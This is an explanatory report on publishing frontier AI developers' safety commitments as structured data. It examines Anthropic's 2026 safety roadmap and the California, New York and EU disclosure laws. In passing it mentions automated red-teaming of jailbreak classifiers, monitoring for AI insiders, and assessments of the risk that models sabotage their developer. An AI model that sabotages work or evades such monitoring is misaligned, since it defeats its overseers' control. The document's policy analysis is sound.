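# Machine-readable safety commitments and progress reports for frontier AI developers

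## What AI developers publish about safety, and what structured data would change

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and coding agents. These models carry serious risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Developers publish a good deal about how they handle such risks, but almost all of it is prose in web pages and PDF files. Readers have to go through these documents and take notes to find out what a company promised, whether the promise has changed and how it compares with a competitor's.

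### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists five parts: the risks the company looks for, the thresholds at which a capability becomes worrying, the tests for whether a model has reached them, the safeguards that follow, and the internal rules for making sure this happens. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of this risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

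A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes in its glossary that companies also use an older name, "model card", for much the same thing. A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic's system cards come out with each release and cover some aspects of risk, while its first Risk Report assessed how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risk, given their capabilities and safeguards. A dated roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) hopes its roadmap will act as a "forcing function" on work that cuts across its departments.

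These documents change often. The changelog in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. Three months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the older framework.

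Manual comparisons go out of date just as fast. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. By mid-2026, Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* described versions 3.3 and 3.1, and Anthropic replaced version 3.3 on July 8.

### Commitments, goals and results

The statements in these documents differ in how binding they are. A commitment is a statement that the developer will or will not do something, with or without conditions. For example, OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A goal is a published aim that has a target date but that the developer does not treat as binding. Anthropic describes its whole roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

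The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's remaining promises about model releases amount to making a good argument, with Anthropic judging whether the argument is good. The complaint about who judges seems right, and it also applies to OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's wording when a risk counts as sufficiently minimized. Anthropic's policy does separate the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone, and an appendix adds commitments that depend on what competitors do. But readers have to work through several tables and the appendix to learn which statements belong in which category.

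The US government has a more exact vocabulary for goals. Under the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA), federal agencies set goals and report on them, and the White House budget office, OMB (2025), expects a performance goal to have an indicator, a target and a time period. The indicator is the measure used to judge progress, the target is the level the agency wants it to reach, and the result is what happened. *Title 31* of the U.S. Code defines a milestone as a scheduled event that marks the completion of a major deliverable or a phase of work.

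Suppose a fictional developer, Norland AI, aims to close reported jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) within 48 hours on average by December 2027. That aim is the goal. The average closing time is the indicator, 48 hours is the target, and hiring a night shift by June might be a milestone. If Norland measures an average of 61 hours in December, that is the result, and Norland has missed its target.

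Norland could also have gamed the measure, which means improving the reported figure without improving, or while harming, the thing it should track. For example, it could have reached 48 hours by no longer classifying its slowest cases as jailbreaks. Under OMB's guidance, agencies that count outputs should have evidence, or at least a clear argument, that those outputs are associated with the outcomes they want, which is a partial defence against gaming.

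A goal can be checkable without a number. When an agency cannot quantify a goal, Title 31 allows it to describe the goal in words if the description is precise enough for an independent person to determine whether the programme meets it. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" would not be precise enough to meet this requirement.

### From a PDF to a record

Machine-readable publication lets software identify each item and its meaning without interpreting prose. A PDF fixes where characters sit on a page. Software can extract the words and search them for "biological", but normally nothing in the file marks where a promise begins, what triggers it or which number is a deadline. OMB makes the same point about ordinary web pages and word-processor files, but adds that publishers can make them machine-readable by building in extra structure.

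Here is a commitment from Norland, first as prose:

> Before we release any model that reaches our High threshold for biological risk, an outside laboratory will test its safeguards for at least 30 days.

And here is the same commitment as a record, which is a set of named fields with a value in each:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | norland-ai/0014 |
| Type | commitment |
| Condition | model reaches High threshold, biological risk |
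| Action | external test of safeguards |
| Minimum length | 30 days |
| Deadline | before release |
| Version | 1, in force from 2027-01-15 |

A schema is a formal description of which fields a record has and what values each may take. A schema for safety commitments might require every record to have an identifier, restrict "type" to a short list such as commitment, goal or milestone, and accept only a whole number of days as the minimum length. Software would then reject a record in which Norland had written "an appropriate period" for the minimum length. Norland could still leave the field blank if the schema allowed it, but a blank field is easier to notice than a vague phrase in a long PDF.

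A schema fixes the form of a record but does little to standardize its vocabulary. Norland's "external test of safeguards" may be another company's "third-party red-teaming of mitigations". A taxonomy addresses this by providing a shared dictionary of defined items that every filer must use to label its disclosures. Each label, called a tag, ties one disclosed fact to one item in the dictionary. If both companies attach the same tag, software can match their promises however differently they word them. A filer that finds no suitable item may create its own label, called a custom tag, but software then cannot match that disclosure with those of other companies. Listed companies already tag their accounts this way, in a format called XBRL.

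The identifier stays the same when the content changes, which makes a version history possible. If Norland cuts the test to 14 days in June 2027, it publishes version 2 of norland-ai/0014 and leaves version 1 on file. Anyone can then search all developers' commitments for those whose minimum test length fell that year.

Some information is lost when a written commitment is converted into structured fields, and some was never in the commitment. Norland, for example, has not said what makes a laboratory "outside", so the laboratory might belong to one of its investors. A better schema could include a field for the relationship between Norland and the laboratory, but only if its designers think to add one.

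A language model can read the PDF and fill in the table by itself, which is enough for many purposes. But the values are then the reader's interpretation, and two readers may get different values where the prose is imprecise. When the developer publishes the record, it chooses the values and is accountable for them.

A safety document can be called "structured" without being machine-readable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for "structured safety documentation" before frontier training runs continue. Its ideal is the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which can be well organised and still be published as a PDF. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) comes closer to a structured record, proposing standardised, machine-readable system cards that would let people compare AI systems side by side.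 Outsiders have also made some records, such as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a dataset of AI governance documents that gives dates, a status and a summary for OpenAI's 2023 framework. The entry describes the framework as a whole, so anyone looking for a particular promise still has to read the document.

### Five meanings of "verifiable"

People who want safety promises to be verifiable may want quite different things:

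1. The statement exists.
2. Nobody has silently changed it.
3. Readers can compare it with other developers' statements.
4. It agrees with the publisher's other statements.
5. It is true.

Structure bears directly on the first four, and only indirectly on truth.

Checking whether a commitment exists can mean reading hundreds of pages. METR read twelve policies to find that nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. With structured records, a query could produce those counts. Records would also make it easier to check whether a company has published the reports it said it would produce. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. If identifiers linked a list of releases to a list of published findings, software could flag a release without findings the same day.

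Outsiders can already detect silent changes with a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if even one character in the file does. ConductAtlas (2026), a monitoring service, stored hashes of OpenAI's page on its newer framework on July 21 and August 11, 2026, found that they differed, and logged an update to the framework. The only difference was a link to a featured article elsewhere on the site. A hash of a whole page shows that something changed, but a person has to check what it was. A hash of the single record norland-ai/0014 would change only when the commitment did. Someone other than Norland needs to keep the old hash, because a company that controls both the record and its history can rewrite both.

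A shared vocabulary matters most for comparing developers' commitments, but it is also hardest to agree on there. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) set developers' frameworks in columns beside the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is about as far as comparison can go with prose. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI and Microsoft both have a level named "High" for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's covers a model that gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help with known threats. Microsoft's covers, among other things, a model that gives such help to a "medium-skilled" person, for instance one with a STEM education, while help for a "low-skilled" person can put a model in the level above, "Critical". The definitions do not settle whether OpenAI's novice is low-skilled or medium-skilled.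 Tagging both levels "High" would therefore make them look comparable when they may not be, and the two companies would first have to agree on a definition.

Structured data from a single company would be enough to check whether its statements agree with each other. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's roadmap gave a target of September 15 in one heading, but the update log on the same page did not mention that date. Software would catch this kind of mismatch immediately. Other mismatches are deliberate. OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that its use of the term does not follow any statutory definition. A person who searches the prose for "catastrophic risk" may miss these caveats. If each definition had its own identifier, a program could at least flag promises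 that use the phrase in different senses, and a person could decide whether the difference matters.

A valid record can still be false. Norland could file one for a 34-day laboratory test that never took place. To discover this, someone would have to see the contract and the test logs, or talk to the people who supposedly did the work. This is the purpose of assurance, in which an independent party checks that a disclosure is accurate and states the scope of the check and its level of confidence. Some outside checking of frontier developers has begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are to independently evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

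Structured data can help such assessors a little by listing definite claims to test. A record can also have fields for the evidence, who checked it and what they left out. Similarly, Title 31 of the US Code requires federal agencies to explain in their performance plans how they will verify their measurements, where the data come from and what limitations the data have. Providing this information doesn't guarantee that an agency's claims are correct.

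Could frontier developers publish their commitments, goals and results as data that anyone can query, and which of the five checks could outsiders then make? The answer depends partly on what developers publish now, what the new disclosure laws require of them, and how outside groups turn developers' prose into scores. The other evidence has to come from organizations that have already tried publishing this way: US agencies with their goals, listed companies with their accounts, and technology suppliers with their security evidence.

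## Anthropic's public safety roadmap in its first year

Anthropic published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, with eight goals. By late October it had closed five of them, after changing the dates or wording of some. It posted dated notes on these changes and kept most of the old wording online, which makes the roadmap a good example of how checkable a public prose record can be.

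### The rewrite of February 2026

The roadmap arrived with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the scheme's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At first, Anthropic could loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

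Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include maintaining Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, such as classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Some more demanding measures are now only recommendations, including security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against state-level attackers who want to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

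Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises to delay in some circumstances. Its appendix on competitors covers three scenarios. If Anthropic has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the list omits the most likely situation, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards.

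The new policy also requires Anthropic to maintain the roadmap and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. None of the later revisions has made the goals binding. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest on November 6, when Cotra (2026) relied on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

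### Eight goals

Anthropic lists its current goals on one page and keeps former ones on another, Anthropic's *Previous goals*. These are the five original goals that have left the current page:

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two projects begun by April 2, "broadly achieved" in October after one delay |
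| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29, no successor goal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None given | Declared fulfilled on July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Moderate, high for some parts | Retired October 19 |
| World-class internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Three goals are still open. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants a system that can investigate misuse of its models with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks. By the same date, it wants to be "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for signs of trouble from human or AI insiders. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October it added two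 policy goals, including a proposal, due December 15, 2026, on how governments can help independent evaluators get deeper access to developers.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The company's red-teaming goal was an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. The test was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the goal because it was a research problem.

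Anthropic finished its work on automated red-teaming almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties Anthropic had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

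Of all the results on the roadmap, this is the easiest to assess, because Anthropic named a test in advance and then reported numbers. But the numbers don't quite match the goal. Anthropic had said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, and it mentioned only biological ones when it reported the result. The best submission on each question also doesn't measure the participants' collective ability. Forty people might find forty different ways past a classifier, and a system that finds one excellent jailbreak may miss most of them. Anthropic does say that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, but it has published neither the underlying report nor the scoring method. It plans a longer blog post on the work.

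### The moonshot projects

In February, Anthropic promised only to start work on ambitious security projects. By April 1, it would choose one to three and set further goals for each.

One of the two projects Anthropic chose was a small simulation of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, narrow channels for remote connections and equally strict physical security. Phase 1, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on May 15. The other project was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that Anthropic can tell which weights produced them. If an attacker secretly altered a model, the signatures should reveal it. A prototype was due on September 30.

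On May 5, ten days before the Phase 1 deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 as well. It said it wanted to spend the resources on its broader list of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the simulation project. It had built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, and had listed the necessary controls. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". The signing prototype, which it now calls "inference verification", runs on production systems. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (the text fragments going into and out of its models), which has already exposed one harmless glitch.

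Whether the simulation project met its goal depends on which sentence of the goal you judge it by. Anthropic described the physical controls as part of the simulation, but it promised only an inventory and a preliminary analysis by the deadline. It seems to have done most of what it promised, though it didn't mention the analysis of timelines in its update. It had also said it would decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing, and it gave no date for that decision. The archive lists the whole goal as "Completed September 30, 2026", and the qualifications appear only in the long note underneath.

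### Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The goal was for Anthropic to keep the public text up to date, check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against that text, and systematically assess how its models behave. These assessments would draw on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and Anthropic would test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

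In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public text of the Constitution. The February version allowed 90 days from "relevant internal updates", while the July version allows 90 days from the deployment, internal or external, of a model trained on the new text. This can allow a much longer delay. Suppose staff revise the Constitution in early January and deploy a model trained on it in early June. The public would see the revision by early April under the old wording, and by the end of August under the new wording. There is a reasonable case for the change, since the public learns little about the models they use from a draft that no deployed model was trained on. However, Anthropic's log entry for the change begins "We clarified", so someone skimming the log for weakened goals would probably miss it.

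The goal was due on October 1, and Anthropic retired it on October 19. Anthropic said it had kept the Constitution current, made alignment with the Constitution a core measure in its automated assessments, and included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards. It said it had also tested its arguments with misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent re-run again flagged nothing.

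A check may find nothing because it is redundant or because it isn't sensitive enough. Dropping it is sensible in the first case, but Anthropic's update gives no sample size or detection rate that would help an outsider tell which case applies. The status "retired" is also uninformative, because at least one part of the goal fell short, others seem to have succeeded, and the company gave no overall grade. Anthropic promises to keep updating the public Constitution under the 90-day rule, and the roadmap now lists this commitment on its own rather than as part of a goal.

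### Data retention and the policy roadmap

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" to protect sensitive information, but it says that offering this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. The roadmap's goal was to write an internal report on this trade-off by April 1 and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that there would be none. Anthropic finished the report on March 29. On May 5 it announced that it would not set a new goal, because it was already starting a major project on retention for certain future models and didn't think another public deadline would help.

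Anthropic did everything it had promised, but outsiders learned very little because they can't read the report, and meeting a deadline for writing it doesn't show whether misuse detection improved. The goal was also hard to fail, since Anthropic could meet it by either setting a successor or declining to set one. One of the new policy goals has the same form, with Anthropic committing to either publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain by then why it decided not to.

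The roadmap for policymakers, a set of proposals for managing the industry's risks worldwide, was a more substantial promise, with a target date of July 1. Anthropic said in its July 8 update that it considers the Advanced AI Framework to fulfil this promise. The framework's publication date is not in the log or the archive.

### What readers still have to work out

Anthropic deserves credit for its record-keeping. Its log has twelve dated entries between April 2 and October 19, most of them with reasons. The archive keeps the full text of each goal's successive versions, so a reader can find the July change to the 90-day rule by comparing two paragraphs. Anthropic even logged its correction of a typo, the stray September 15 date for the Phase 1 deadline. It made the correction on July 29, about twelve weeks after setting the real date.

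The dates Anthropic published don't always show whether it met its deadlines. The data-retention report was finished before its April 1 target, but the archive lists it as "Completed May 5, 2026", which is the day Anthropic removed the goal from the page. For the moonshot launch, Anthropic says only that it had finished "by April 2nd", a day after the target, so it is unclear whether the launch was on time.

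Anthropic's archive is supposed to hold every goal that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified", including any it has weakened. In October the company added datacenter physical security and platform security to its list of security improvements, but the archive has no entry for the earlier version. Perhaps Anthropic didn't consider the addition meaningful. But the target is a "strong majority" of the list, so a longer list changes how many improvements the target requires.

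Other parts of the page are out of date. A section on what Anthropic expects to have in place as capabilities advance refers to "the goals listed above" and names the red-teaming, moonshot and policymaker goals, which no longer appear above it. The same section, under a heading dated February 22, puts the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models at "very low". According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the category that covers such sabotage, from "very low" to "low".

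Most of these problems would be easy to fix. Separate fields for the target, completion and removal dates would settle the question about data retention. Fields would help less with the moonshot and Constitution goals, where someone has to judge how much of a partly finished project counts.

### Who grades the goals

At present, Anthropic itself judges whether it has met its goals. In twelve log entries, it has described goals as completed, broadly achieved, moved, clarified or retired, but never as missed. Most of these descriptions seem fair.

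In the policy, Anthropic says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Outsiders can hardly check this. When the company postponed Phase 1, it cited better uses for the same people, and only insiders could tell whether the project was also going badly. About once a year, a third party is to review whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not the substantive outcomes. The reviewer could presumably confirm that a roadmap exists and is updated without judging whether the moonshots succeeded.

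The public roadmap is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacts it to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) receive the unredacted text, so a fairly large group of people could notice a misleading public grade. Risk Reports follow different rules. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received the fully unredacted version. They now receive a minimally redacted one, and Anthropic must share the fully unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must also disclose each redaction in the public Risk Report. The policy doesn't require this for the roadmap, which carries a general note instead.

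### The argument over non-binding goals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends the change partly by arguing that the old commitments distorted Anthropic's judgment. In Williams and Freund's summary of the argument, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The argument is that a goal with no such penalty makes it easier to be honest about risk.

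The other part of the defence is Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards a target they can reach than towards an ideal they can't, and that the old requirements for the most capable models had become unreachable on any realistic schedule. The remaining incentive is to avoid embarrassment, annoyed executives and worse performance reviews. Karnofsky concedes that this is weaker than the threat of having to stop training new models, and doesn't claim to know that it will work.

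Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a policy this flexible comes down to trusting Anthropic. "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments," he wrote, adding that nothing in it would stop a release. He also wondered whether the company was using the word "goals" to avoid breaking new state laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's side replies that a company under competitive pressure would have abandoned the pause commitment when it began to hurt, so admitting this early is better than pretending. This is a good argument against making promises one won't keep, but a weaker one against smaller promises that Anthropic could keep. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as a minimum budget or staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability.

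Williams and Freund at first took a "rather negative" view, worrying that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the retreat without the new reporting. They changed their minds after a closer reading, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the roadmap replaced vague future standards with concrete near-term steps. They still objected to self-assessment, writing that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework".

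Mowshowitz also changed his mind, at least about Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, he says his early scepticism was wrong and that Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. One of its disclosures was an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that the company had failed to notice. This is decent evidence that a document can be candid even without penalties.

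The roadmap's own record doesn't clearly show whether public deadlines changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal early, as Karnofsky would predict, but it might have built the same system without a public deadline. It postponed Phase 1 when other work seemed more valuable, which could be good management or a sign that the deadline had little effect. Karnofsky also hopes that outsiders will compare companies' roadmaps and that this will push each company to write a better one. Other companies would have to publish roadmaps first, and the comparison would be much faster if nobody had to reconstruct the outcomes by hand.

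### METR's view from inside

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's Risk Reports in more depth than its roadmap. In May, METR (2026) judged that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated R&D, meaning AI systems that take over AI research. It then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

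Later reviews had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and their conclusions did not change. METR had far more information for the section on automated R&D. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers.

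This access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

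The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would also have been accurate for 1.2, and readers could not tell how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

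In METR's companion study, most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa notes that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, but this estimate was subjective and very uncertain.

Readers can't fully check these numbers either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling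 officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. That seems right to me for one assessment, though the public now has to trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic.

The factor of two matters because the policy attaches consequences to it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches its automated R&D threshold if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the factor of two as evidence that the company had already reached this threshold. Anthropic had just told investors in a securities filing that it might reach it imminently. In an amended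 filing on November 10, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

The policy requires a full external review if a future Risk Report covers models past the threshold and its redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to have in place at that point, including "eyes on everything" monitoring of its own AI development. The roadmap's deadline for that monitoring is January 1, 2027, seven weeks after the company announced that it had met the threshold.

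## What the disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU require, and in what form

Anthropic chose the content and format of its roadmap, but laws now regulate some other safety documents. California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026, the EU has its own rules, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws are fairly specific about the topics a developer must cover but leave the form almost entirely open, so a developer can meet nearly all its public duties with prose on its own website.

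| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers using more than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Developers using at least 10²⁵ training operations |
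| For the public | Safety framework, report with each release | Same | Summaries, where needed to deal with systemic risk |
| For the authority only | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Same | Full model reports, incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
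| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Template for safety content | None | None in the statute | None |

### California

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue (including that of affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the Act's opening findings, the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

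The Act standardizes the topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover. There are ten, including how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This gives readers some protection against unannounced changes, but the developer makes the first judgment about what is material, and the Act doesn't require it to keep the old version online. Anthropic keeps an archive of its former goals, which goes further than California requires.

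Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report has seven items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, most of which would fit in a table. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. The Act lets a company put all this in a larger document such as a system card, so even the release date could legally be deep inside a long PDF.

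Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. If they do, they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years.

The incident report is the closest thing in the Act to a structured record. California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way to report four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The second and third are free text. The public can't query these reports, because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law. The office will instead publish anonymized summaries each year. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists this among the provisions that begin by January 1, 2027.

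The Act supplies some common definitions, but it defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. The part on incident reports counts theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while the part that protects whistleblowers also counts theft that leads only to property damage. Software that matched incidents by that phrase alone would mix up the two meanings.

### New York and Illinois

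New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and ten topics as California's law, and almost the same findings, including the call for "standardized" disclosure.

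California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) call for one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide that METR published for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) take this to mean that New York's frameworks must be more detailed. New York's statute sets no minimum length and offers no template, so how much detail is enough still has to be decided.

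New York prescribes a form for one document, the disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing this statement "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office", according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The office is a new one in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

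None of the listed items concerns safety, but the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders could use it to check whether each company has a framework online. They now have to work out which companies the law covers, partly from revenue and compute figures that private companies may not disclose.

New York could also go further without another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the new office has rulemaking authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad. Nobody has yet tested whether this authority covers the format of frameworks that companies publish on their own websites. If it does, New York is the American regime most likely to adopt a common format soon.

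Illinois has also enacted a law, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies as S.B. 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the Illinois law's list of topics follows California's as closely as New York's does, one template could serve all three states.

### The European Union

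The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under the AI Act, a developer that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter, while Meta has declined.

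A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show that it complies by other means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. These analyses could be easier to compare with one another than the signatories' own documents are, since each would start from the Code's list of measures.

The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to write a framework, much like the American ones, and a Model Report on each covered model. The Model Report sets out the developer's risk assessment and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must send it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. They have to publish summaries only if and insofar as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chapter specifies what these documents must contain but gives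 no template.

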